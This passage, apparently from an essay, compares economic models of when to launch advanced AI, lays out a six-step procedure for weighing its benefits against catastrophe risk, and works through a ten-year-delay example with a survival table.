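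Four of the five works use the methods of economics, but their conclusions differ from one another about as much as they differ from Bostrom's. The four describe the choice in the same terms, using utility functions and discount rates, but economics did not determine which values to put in.

### A procedure for comparing benefits and hazards

Ruan argues that consumption, utility or survival alone leaves out much of what makes a life good, and that any valuation should state its beneficiaries, its baseline, its time horizon and who may legitimately decide. Combining those requirements with the models above gives six steps:

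1. List the realistic options, including delay, and describe what would happen under each. "No AI" is not a risk-free baseline.
2. Say whose lives count. Calculate the results separately for people alive today and for future generations.
3. For each option, estimate the total risk over the same period, including existing hazards that AI might remove.
4. Record wealth and years of life separately before combining them, and leave out any benefit that a safer route would provide at the same time.
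5. Change the uncertain assumptions one at a time, especially the curvature of utility, the discount rate and the pace of safety research. Report the level of risk at which the best option changes.
6. State which harms would be irreversible, who would bear them, and whether those people have a say.

The earlier example of a ten-year delay shows how this works. The AI risk is 6% now and would be 3% in ten years, and existing hazards add 0.1% a year until AI removes them. Bostrom's death rates give the chance that a person lives to receive AI's medical benefits:

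| Outcome | Launch now | Launch in ten years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation survives the century | 94% | 96% | 90% |
| An average person alive today lives to benefit | 94% | 76% | 0% |
| A healthy 20-year-old lives to benefit | 94% | 96% | 0% |

The delay is worthwhile for civilisation if it brings the AI risk below about 5%. It is not worthwhile for the average person even if it removes the risk completely, because about 22% of people would die during the ten years. The 20-year-old is very likely to survive the wait and is better off with the delay. People who accepted every figure in the table could still disagree about when to launch.
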